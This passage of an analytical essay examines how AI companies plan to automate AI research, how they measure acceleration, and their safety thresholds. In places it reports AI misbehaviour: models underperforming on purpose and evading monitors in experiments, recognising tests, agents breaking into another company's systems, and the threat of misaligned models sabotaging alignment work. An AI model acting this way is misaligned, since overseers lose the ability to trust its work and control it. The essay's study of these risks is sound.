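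Carlsmith gives several reasons why the window between AI becoming very helpful and becoming able to take over might be of no use. AI might become able to take over first, the window might be too short to matter, or people might fail to get good safety work out of systems capable of it. Some people reject the strategy of using AI for safety work altogether. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues, who call it an "ordering error" to rely on AI for alignment, because AI must be aligned before anyone can rely on it. He thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI labour without a serious attempt, partly because he expects a long global pause to be very hard to achieve. But he worries that the idea could give cover to people who want to push ahead with dangerous capabilities.

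A reader on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, objected that Carlsmith's essay sorts existing opinions about AI better than it describes how AI systems might behave. The reader also said that treating capability as one number is an obvious oversimplification, which Carlsmith accepts. This oversimplification matters because real systems are much better at some things than others. Pachocki writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, while a theory of generalisation is still out of reach. A model could therefore become hard to contain before it is much use for the deepest alignment problems. Breaking out of a computer system is far short of disempowering humanity, but it removes one of the countermeasures that keep the window open.

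#### Bowman's checklist

In 2024, Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, described a similar sequence in a checklist of what a company like his would need to do. He presented it as his own view and expected most of his colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points.

The checklist has three chapters. In the first, the company prepares by learning to get a great deal of useful work out of roughly human-level AI "without anything going off the rails", and by building safeguards outside the AI in case it tries to cause harm. Alignment need not be perfect at this point, because nobody would yet trust AI with the highest-stakes decisions. In the second chapter, which Bowman named "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", AI speeds up both capabilities and safety research, and human-level automated researchers help find methods for aligning much smarter systems. People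 mainly have to stay well enough informed to judge how the work is going. By the third chapter, AI is broadly superhuman, and a company that has not solved the core safety problems is unlikely to recover from a major mistake.

Bowman's second chapter resembles Carlsmith's window, but Carlsmith's window closes when AI could take over, while Bowman's chapter may end abruptly when AI-assisted research sets off an intelligence explosion. By then the company must have "fully, perfectly solved" alignment or something nearly as hard. Bowman doesn't say how long the company would have.

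A comment under the post challenges two parts of Bowman's plan. Bowman would have the company withstand all but the most sophisticated state attackers during early human-level AI, and leave full protection until later. The commenter argues that a model able to speed up capabilities research more than fivefold would already be a valuable enough target to need the strongest security. The commenter also sees few plausible research projects that could "perfectly solve" alignment. They would rather aim for AI that is about as able as the best human experts and trustworthy enough to take over the work, and then have more than three years before anyone has to build anything much smarter.

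#### Which companies assume such a range

OpenAI most clearly assumes that an AI system can be good enough to advance alignment while people can still supervise it. In 2023 it planned for a "roughly human-level" alignment researcher, and Carlsmith cites that plan and Bowman's checklist as examples of the approach. In 2026 OpenAI still wants a researcher that works under human supervision, which makes sense only under that assumption.

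Anthropic makes a similar assumption about its present models. In a part of the roadmap dated February 2026, it wrote that people increasingly relied on these models for high-stakes code, but that its tests and monitoring made the risk of catastrophic sabotage "very low (though not negligible)". It bases this partly on how the models behave when tested, so it is not claiming that they would be unable to do harm if they had harmful aims.

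Google DeepMind's bootstrapping plan, as Shah and colleagues describe it, requires more than Carlsmith's two conditions. It has to start with an aligned model, while Carlsmith's window requires only that a misaligned model be unable to take over. Their reasoning helps explain his worry about getting good work out of AI, because a company might contain a misaligned model perfectly and still receive alignment research that is useless or subtly wrong.

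### The shared argument

None of the companies sets out its whole case step by step, so the four premises are a reconstruction. If the premises about detection, restraint, benefit and trust are all true, a company can conclude that it may pursue AI research automation without unacceptable risk.

Shah and colleagues make the fullest case that danger can be detected. They assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly as companies put in more computing power, data and research effort. This allows for some surprises, as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general. Progress could still jump in calendar time, because automation would quickly add a great deal of research effort. The people watching for danger would then need AI help too.

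OpenAI makes the plainest promise of restraint. It says it will respond appropriately, "including by slowing or stopping" development or deployment, whenever it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk. Bowman argued in 2024 that Anthropic must prepare for a pause in advance, because in the worst case a pause could threaten the company's survival.

Shah and colleagues argue that AI will probably accelerate capabilities and safety research "at roughly similar rates" for the foreseeable future, because the two share many tasks. They find the longer term hard to predict, and say that companies may have to invest more in applying AI to safety if automation favours capabilities. OpenAI is more doubtful and says it cannot assume that safety will keep pace.

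Pachocki wants the increasingly automated research process to produce new alignment methods and theories, and wants companies to "iteratively build up safety cases for more capable AIs". Some of the evidence in those safety cases would come from AI systems, so people would need grounds for trusting it. Shah and colleagues raise the same problem, warning that a misaligned model could sabotage bootstrapping.

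The companies are more confident in some of these premises than in others. Google DeepMind's researchers defend the premise of continuity with several arguments and a review of past technologies. The premise of restraint rests on a promise that the company making it can break. The companies say that the premises of benefit and trust depend largely on research problems that are still unsolved.

### The argument from competition

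The companies also argue that other developers will automate AI research whatever they themselves do. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". Bowman made staying close to the frontier perhaps the top priority of his first chapter because safety researchers need access to the most advanced models, though he made this subject to potentially very demanding safety constraints. Shah and colleagues write that if an incautious developer races ahead, "restraint from other developers may not accomplish very much". Anthropic wants safety policies that avoid "slowing the AI development of democracies relative to that of autocracies".

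Competition gives a company a reason to go ahead even if it cannot be sure that doing so is safe, whereas the four premises are meant to show that it can go ahead safely. Suppose a company believes that its own automated research has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, but that the chance is 20% if a careless rival gets there first. It might reasonably decide to compete, but it would still be taking a 10% chance of disaster, which few people would call acceptably safe. If its entry made the rival hurry, both figures would rise.

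The argument also gives a company less reason to slow down at the threshold if it believes its rivals will carry on regardless, since it would lose its lead and might prevent nothing. If each company thinks of itself as the careful one, they can all reason this way and together produce the race that each is worried about.

Pachocki thinks the current path leads to greatly accelerated AI research, but he says he does not mean that this acceleration, especially in the short term, is the right thing for researchers to pursue collectively. Competition may explain what one company does on its own, but it is also the best argument for an agreement among all of them. Pachocki also calls for international coordination.

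His case for defence is more specific. He expects some AI agents to pursue their own objectives and to trick, bargain with or blackmail people. He also expects AI to help people develop dangerous technologies such as engineered pathogens. He argues that defenders will need powerful AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection. Kahn's charge of circularity applies to the industry as a whole, because much of the danger would come from the same race. But a single company that cannot stop its rivals still needs defence.

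But the need for strong defensive AI only partly justifies automating AI research. Pachocki says there is a narrow window in which to use "the best available models" to tighten the security of critical systems, and a company can do that with models it already has. Automated research becomes necessary for defence only if attackers would otherwise get ahead. Pachocki also says that defensive AI has to be aligned. A company that could not trust its automated alignment research would have the same trouble trusting the defensive AI that research produced.

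### Where the companies differ

Google DeepMind relies most on technical safeguards, at least in the 2025 paper. Its researchers describe governance as at least as important as technical work but leave it outside their scope. They explain why automated research would be dangerous and how it could help, but say little about the tension between these two roles. They treat acceleration as something that may happen to them and do not discuss whether Google should help bring it about. The paper is a research agenda and is more than a year older than the statements from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it may not reflect everything the company would say in 2026.

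Of the three, OpenAI puts the most weight on public reporting. It wants the law to require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and it plans to keep reporting even without such a law. This lets outsiders see how far automation has gone but gives them no way to stop it. Pachocki wants to go further and turn company policies like the Preparedness Framework into widely mandated safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He also believes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

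Slowing down is the most explicit part of Anthropic's policy agenda. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) lists automated research as a risk that could amplify three others: biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It argues that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and that governments need the legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. That authority would do little about a model that a company used only for its own research, unless the law also covered internal deployment. In October the company added a goal that addresses this gap more directly. By 15 January 2027 it will either publish proposals aimed at the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to. It gave its reason in the roadmap: "Speed itself could become an important risk factor."

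Anthropic is asking for the world to have the option of slowing down, which is different from committing to slow down alone. It also admits that ideas for making society more resilient to automated research are "less developed" than those for biology and cybersecurity.

### Whether the argument is consistent

A company can call something a severe risk and hurry to build it without contradicting itself, because something can be both dangerous and useful. Anaesthetics can kill, but hospitals use them every day because an anaesthetist watches the patient and can lower the dose. The comparison shows only that the companies' position is consistent, since hospitals have long experience with anaesthetics and nobody has any experience with fully automated AI research. A critic who thinks the policy is wrong has to show that at least one of the four premises is false.

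The premises can make up for one another to some extent. Suppose automation could make capabilities research *c* times as fast and safety research *s* times as fast, and the company lets capabilities research run at a fraction *f* of its possible speed. Safety research keeps pace if

*s* ≥ *f* × *c*

If automation could speed up capabilities research fivefold but safety research only twofold, *f* can be at most 0.4 for safety research to keep pace. The company would have to hold capabilities research to 40% of its possible speed, which is still twice its speed before automation. Slowing capabilities research more can therefore make up for a smaller speedup in safety research. Competition pushes *f* towards 1, and as *f* approaches 1, safety research has to gain as much from automation as capabilities research does.

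Keeping pace with capabilities research is also only enough if safety research is adequate to start with. If Pachocki is right that no company could keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, safety research already falls short. It would then have to gain more from automation than capabilities research does, or companies would have to slow AI development first.

Trust in the AI systems is harder to replace. Shah and colleagues expect people to need AI help to watch for danger once research accelerates, and Anthropic plans to have AI inspect the records of the company's own development work. If those systems are unreliable, a company may also fail to notice that it has reached the threshold, and so have no reason to slow down.

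Confidence in the argument as a whole should reflect the chance that all four premises are true. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, that chance would be only 41%. But the premises are not independent, because the same unreliable AI could undermine several of them at once. They are therefore more likely to hold or fail together, so 41% may be too low, but one undetected fault could also defeat several protections that looked separate.

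## Whether a company can tell that it has reached the threshold

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each judged whether several of their models had reached the threshold. These judgments are a practical test of whether a company can tell. Both companies drew on tests of research skill, surveys of their own staff, and measurements of how fast their models were improving.

### Tests, surveys and the pace of progress

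Tests could in principle give the earliest warning. OpenAI used five to judge the research skill of GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026. The blogger thezvi lists them in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In one, the model receives code and logs from a failed OpenAI experiment and has to find out why it failed. In another, it has to shorten the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy. Tests like these need an outcome that someone can score, but much of a researcher's job, such as choosing a question or suspecting that a result is too good to be true, has no such outcome. A test also stops being informative once models reach the maximum score.

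A model might also score below its real ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes experiments in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors. The model could underperform on purpose without being caught. Because it was following instructions, the experiments aren't evidence that it underperforms on its own initiative, but they do make a low score weaker evidence of low ability. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

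Staff surveys cover the parts of the job that tests leave out, because people who work with a model every day can compare it with a colleague. But these employees have to guess how their work would have gone without the model, and they work for the company that wants to release it.

The pace of progress reflects every part of research, including judgement and teamwork. Under Google's framework, the company can count its own success at accelerating research as evidence of a model's capabilities. But a model's help with research shows up only in the scores of its successors, which also reflect everything else that went into them.

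### Sixteen members of staff

In February 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report covering Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models. One section argued that the risk of any of these models causing a catastrophe by automating research, in AI or another field, was very low. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the section argued that Opus 4.6 was not at or very close to the point of fully automating AI research, and that AI research, the field Anthropic understands best, could serve as an early proxy for other fields.

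The first step relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as those who thought it was 1%, though the two estimates would call for very different precautions.

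Five of the 16 did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic concluded that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it would not have corrected any mistakes in the other direction.

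The survey's wording was slanted in the same direction. Staff were told at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs to the company's decision, and the table with the crucial question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had also made it doubt that people can judge such effects accurately. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

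METR's most important objection was to the inference drawn from the survey. AI might dramatically accelerate research even if Opus 4.6 could not fully automate it. METR gave the example of AI systems that write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people choose the direction. No researcher's job would have disappeared entirely, but progress could be far faster. A survey about replacing a junior researcher would not detect this, and neither would any threshold that depends on full automation.

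METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had had only the evidence in the original report. The record of public use is reassuring about Opus 4.6, but it did not exist at the time of release, and it would never exist for a model that a company did not release.

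### Four times the work, less than twice the progress

Anthropic used a broader argument for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it judged under version 3.1 of its policy. hugobowne's *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of that part of the system card, says a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could do neither, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

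The tests helped little because the model beat the best human performance on every automated research task in the set. In a new survey, only one of 18 employees thought it could replace an entry-level researcher. The others said it was weak at handling ambiguous tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities and verifying its own work. Outside testing by METR and Epoch AI found a large improvement in the model's usefulness for research, but also poor judgement and overconfident conclusions.

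The measured pace of progress was harder to explain away. Anthropic tracks it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number, and the trend had become between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep. Nearly all of that range lies above the twofold pace in Anthropic's definition. The ruling therefore depended on what had caused the change, and Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking it was not AI:

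- It traced the gains to particular advances by human researchers, and interviewed the people involved.
- The index reflects the work that went into building a model, so it could not show what Mythos Preview itself contributed.
- Staff were about four times as productive with the model, which Anthropic considered well short of what a doubling of progress would take.
- Early claims that AI had produced large research gains did not hold up when Anthropic looked into them.

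By Amdahl's law, fourfold productivity doubles the overall speed only if waiting for experiments takes up no more than a third of a project. Anthropic's third reason is therefore plausible, but it depends on how much of a project is spent waiting, which the company would have to measure.

The interviews are weaker evidence than they sound, because a person may have had the idea behind an advance while AI wrote the code and ran the twenty experiments that showed it worked. People would rightly credit the colleague who had the idea, even though AI had brought the advance forward by months. METR's example of automated execution under human direction describes the same situation. Anthropic's second reason is also weaker than it might seem, because an index that cannot yet show what the model contributes cannot show that the contribution is small.

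### An estimate that rose from 1.5 to 1.9

Anthropic's later estimates moved towards its threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times.

Also in September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work while people supervise. The figure for August was 26%, up from less than 1% in February. The index depends partly on AI judgement, because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. thezvi quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend and projected that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. His projection is based on only a few months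 of rapid growth.

The index gives little direct information about pace. If the 26% had taken no time and everything else had gone at its old speed, research would have been at most 1.35 times as fast. But AI also speeds up the work that people still lead, and employees told METR that most of the acceleration came from this assistance. The index therefore leaves out what was probably the larger effect in 2026.

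METR learned this during an investigation inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic had said in an August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, and invited METR to examine that claim. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. In the spring, METR had recommended that Anthropic report some of this information, such as algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on research, because these figures might reveal acceleration earlier than a survey would.

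In its report of 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that this estimate was higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

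METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. It also thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the trend first steepened. That fits Anthropic's explanation of the Mythos Preview results reasonably well. Human advances may have started the acceleration, and AI may have sustained it. If so, Anthropic's explanation was correct when it made its ruling but mostly wrong a few months later, even though the line on the chart looked much the same.

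Staff estimates of their own productivity rose faster than any of these figures. In informal polls reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people using Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

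### Whether Anthropic has crossed its line

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold. METR did not measure quite what the policy describes, although the doubling it measured does seem to match the policy's threshold of two years' progress in one year.

Anthropic's policy uses progress from 2018 to 2024 as its baseline, whereas METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025. If AI advanced faster in METR's baseline period than in Anthropic's, a doubling on METR's baseline would be more than a doubling on Anthropic's. But METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it is.

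They also differ in scope, since the policy is about aggregate capabilities and METR's estimate covers tasks with answers that are easy to check. Reinforcement learning works well on such tasks because a program can check whether the model succeeded, so models may be improving more slowly at everything else. According to Infobae, METR gives this as one reason the index may overstate the gain.

A company also has to work out how much of the speed-up AI caused. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the baseline. thezvi notes that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch AI's original index and has now drawn level, so part of its steeper trend may come from catching up, which is easier than advancing the frontier.

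None of these differences is large enough to show that Anthropic is safely below its threshold. The measurement's margin of error still includes the threshold, so the ruling depends on how much proof the company wants. If the interval keeps its present proportions as the estimate changes, a company that waited for the bottom of the interval to reach two would rule that it had crossed the threshold at a best estimate of about 2.5. A company that ruled as soon as the top reached two would do so at about 1.4. Anthropic's estimate passed the lower figure no later than the Opus 5.5 card.

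Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised an analysis "in the coming weeks" of where the company stood in relation to its policy. At the time, Anthropic's most recent formal position was the one in its August report, from before METR had seen the results of the newest models.

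### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Three days later it announced that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model the company has deployed externally to reach High for self-improvement, which means that OpenAI had not rated GPT-6 Astra as High. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Sol below High, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported.

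The September claim and the September ruling are compatible in principle. An intern who needs direction is less useful than the "highly performant mid-career research engineer" in OpenAI's definition of High, and the agents did need direction. OpenAI reported that in the six months before the announcement, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But High depends on how much researchers gain, not on how senior the model seems, and by mid-August the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, had said that he would choose the earlier GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*.

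OpenAI's figures for November are more detailed. Between March and October, the agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied greatly by type of work. OpenAI put it at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that even apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

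These percentages are for agents working alone, while OpenAI's claim was about work under human direction. An agent that fails most four-to-eight-hour tasks on its own might therefore still match an intern who can handle several days of work. The percentages also depend on which tasks people give the agents. As agents improve, researchers give them harder work, which can hold the success rate down even as the agents become more useful. An AI classifier judged the September results, and OpenAI left out the cases whose outcome was uncertain.

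A survey measures something closer to the High threshold. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. By that answer, six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without, so each person's agents do about two-thirds of a colleague's work. High is set at one engineering assistant for each researcher. If an assistant contributes somewhat less than an average team member, the gain implied by the survey is close to High, which fits the ruling on GPT-6.2 Astra.

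The comparison is rough because the people surveyed did not actually have to give anyone up, and METR's doubts about whether staff can judge AI's effect on their work apply here too. OpenAI's definition also compares researchers with their position in 2024, whereas people asked about losing "frontier" agents may have imagined falling back on somewhat older ones, in which case their answers would understate the gain since 2024.

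In response to a separate question, the median researcher said they would have given up 30% of the team's computing power. Researchers would give up a larger share of their colleagues than of their computing power, which suggests that experiments are an important constraint on research at OpenAI, and that research there has sped up by less than the headcount figure implies.

OpenAI is much further from its Critical level. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that, on OpenAI's version of the capabilities index, its models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for frontier models since late 2024 was 14 points a year. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but comparing them suggests progress about 1.2 times as fast, whereas the lagging indicator for Critical is five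 times the pace of 2024. There is also little sign of the superhuman research scientist described in the leading indicator. OpenAI's staff attributed most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to people, although one pre-training specialist said that an agent had suggested important ideas.

The contrast with Anthropic is puzzling, since researchers at both companies use agents heavily. Anthropic may have gained more from AI, it may have been catching up, or the two versions of the index may behave differently. Readers can't tell whether one company has accelerated much more than the other until someone measures both the same way.

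OpenAI's tests for High also don't match its definition. All five measure the model's skill at particular tasks, and none measures how much more OpenAI's researchers get done. thezvi considers the tests too few to give a good picture on their own, but adequate when combined with experience of using the model inside the company. That experience is probably the better evidence, but outsiders see only what OpenAI chooses to publish of it.

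### Who else has looked

Outsiders have tested OpenAI's models less for self-improvement than for the other capabilities the company tracks. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* reports that self-improvement was the only category for which the GPT-5.5 system card named no external evaluator. Outside groups, including government institutes, had tested the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity. thezvi's account of the GPT-6.2 card again names outside testers for those two fields, but the self-improvement tests it lists are OpenAI's own.

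The difference has practical causes. An outside laboratory can test whether a model knows how to make a pathogen without learning much about the company that built it. To measure how far the model speeds up the company's research, the laboratory needs to see unreleased models, training records and employees at work. METR's investigation of Anthropic shows that a company can allow such access. The investigation went well beyond METR's earlier review of the Risk Report, for which Anthropic supplied a supplementary document and answered questions.

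METR's independence had limits in both cases. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the spring review, but it allowed publication and removed nothing. In the autumn, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks and most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR could state that its conclusions depended on redacted material but could not disclose it.

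McCandlish argued in defence that an exact account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would tell other developers how to go faster. The second concern is serious, given what the threshold is for, but it would not prevent a regulator or a second group of evaluators from checking METR's reasoning in confidence. thezvi proposes that Congress obtain the full report.

People without an invitation can also find out less because some models are unreleased. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October. Someone who plotted only the public models could reasonably have concluded that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying trend had not changed. Specialists were also surprised. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's team had not expected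 a substantial acceleration.

### Before the crossing or after it

A company that defines its threshold by the pace of progress will usually confirm the crossing late, because it has to build several more models before it can distinguish a steeper trend from chance. METR's estimate of 1.9 is based on about a year of results.

Thresholds that describe an ability could give earlier notice, but only while the tests still distinguish between models. Anthropic's tests had stopped doing so by the time of Mythos Preview. OpenAI's ruling on GPT-6.2 Astra came with the model's public release, after its staff had begun using it. OpenAI called it the first *externally* deployed model at High, so an internal model may have reached that level sooner.

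The share of research that AI can do alone may be a better early sign, because it rises before the pace does. In the simplest case, where automated work takes no time and the rest goes at its old speed, automating half the work doubles the pace, automating 80% makes it five times as fast, and 90% ten times as fast. If the share rose from zero by ten percentage points every three months, the pace would take 15 months to double but only nine more to reach five times its original speed. A company could therefore have less time between Anthropic's threshold and OpenAI's Critical level than it took to reach Anthropic's threshold.

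Waiting for experiments would flatten that curve by an unknown amount. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this answer and had changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more information. A company can learn from measurements of this kind that it is approaching a threshold, and roughly how fast, but not in which month it will cross.

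Such a warning is useful to a company that acts before it has proof. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. By that standard, Anthropic would have to treat its own threshold of two as crossed, since METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic instead waits for a measurement that rules out any figure below two, it will learn that it crossed the threshold only some time after it happened.

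## What the companies must do at the threshold, and whether they slow down

A company's safety framework sets out what the company must do once it decides that a model has reached the research-automation threshold. Google DeepMind must justify using the model for research but can keep training it. OpenAI must halt development at the higher of its two levels. Anthropic had promised to stop if its safeguards weren't ready, but withdrew that promise in February 2026.

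### Google DeepMind: a safety case before use

Google asks for two kinds of protection. The first is security against theft or alteration of the model's weights, graded on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Google recommends RAND level 3 at its acceleration level, with controls that stop anyone from accessing the weights alone. At its automation level it recommends RAND level 4, with the weights isolated and the data centres better guarded. It does not go above 3 at the acceleration level because heavy security hampers research, and because it expects the speed-up to come from models built into a company's working methods, so a thief who had only the weights would gain less.

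The second kind of protection concerns how people use the model. Google must write a safety case, and an internal governance body must accept it, before the company releases a model at either level or uses it for high-risk internal work. One of Google's examples of such work is "automating ML R&D", so the rule covers the use that makes these models dangerous. It does not cover "further development", so Google can keep training the model and start on the next one while the safety case is unfinished.

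This exception is defensible, since a model still in training does not do or speed up research for the company. But models now have tools and considerable freedom during training and testing. In July 2026, three months after Google wrote its rule, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

The rule also has a timing problem. A model reaches the acceleration level only after Google has used it to speed up AI development, so the high-risk use comes before the threshold that would require a safety case for it. Google says it monitors models throughout their life cycles, but it promises a full assessment only before a model's first external release and sets no such deadline for internal use. The lower "tracked" level partly makes up for this, because once a model is stealthy and aware enough to reach it, Google must assess the risks of high-risk internal use, though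 without a full safety case.

### OpenAI: little at High, a halt at Critical

The only safeguard that OpenAI lists for a model that is High in self-improvement is security that meets its High standard. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, it also lists protection against misuse before release and protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI names a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response for any model that is High in any category, which would partly reduce this difference.

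In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, crossing its first research-automation threshold. Going by the framework's list of safeguards, this required nothing new, because OpenAI had been treating models as High in cybersecurity since February, which already required the same security standard.

OpenAI's duty at Critical is much heavier. It must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Those safeguards must then reduce the risk sufficiently for as long as development continues, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. OpenAI's leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, advised by an internal group that tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". A halt therefore lasts until OpenAI itself is satisfied, and it could be very short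 if the standard were already written. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it had not done so when Astra reached that level in cybersecurity.

### Anthropic: the pledge it dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic set safeguards that it had to have in place at each capability level. At AI R&D-4, the level of an entry-level researcher, it required strong security against thieves other than states. It also required an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how the company had dealt with them. At AI R&D-5, which meant a dramatic acceleration, it required at least enough security to keep out states. If Anthropic could not show that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

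*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the research blog of the policy institute GovAI, describes the old policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Some people doubt that the policy ever promised a pause even if other developers didn't pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant pointed out that an earlier essay on such commitments had discussed escape clauses and predicted that results would come mainly through government policy. Another replied that the essay also spoke of delaying development "if needed", and that it would be odd if this had meant only when other developers delayed too.

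Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In announcing the change, it explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, which made a weak case for asking others to act. It added that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the higher levels by itself. As an example, it cited RAND's view that its level 5 security is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have formally kept its promise by writing easier requirements, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

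Anthropic recommends security at roughly level 4 for automated research. RAND's verdict was about a higher level, so it makes the problem look harder than it is here, though most companies still couldn't manage level 4.

Under version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's own plan for automated research relies mainly on its safety roadmap, which includes research on much stronger security, the central records of AI development and systematic alignment assessments. Anthropic must also publish Risk Reports on all of this and have at least one outside expert review them. It calls the roadmap's goals public targets rather than "hard commitments". It recommends that the industry do much more, with each developer making a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by a powerful state and the company's own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe.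 Anthropic says the developer should also argue that the models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

Version 3.4 no longer compares progress with 2018 to 2024. Anthropic now looks for progress at twice the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Either an expected or an observed doubling counts, and Anthropic has to find only that AI is plausibly a substantial cause. The new baseline removes one mismatch with METR's measurements, but if METR's baseline years were unusually slow, Anthropic's fastest earlier pace would be harder to double.

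If Anthropic accepted that it had crossed this threshold, it would have to explain itself in public and submit to outside review, but its policy would not require it to stop training.

### The duties side by side

| Threshold | Security | Other safeguards | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: acceleration level 1 | RAND level 3, recommended | Safety case before release or high-risk internal use | Can continue |
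| Google: automation level 1 | RAND level 4, recommended | As above | Can continue |
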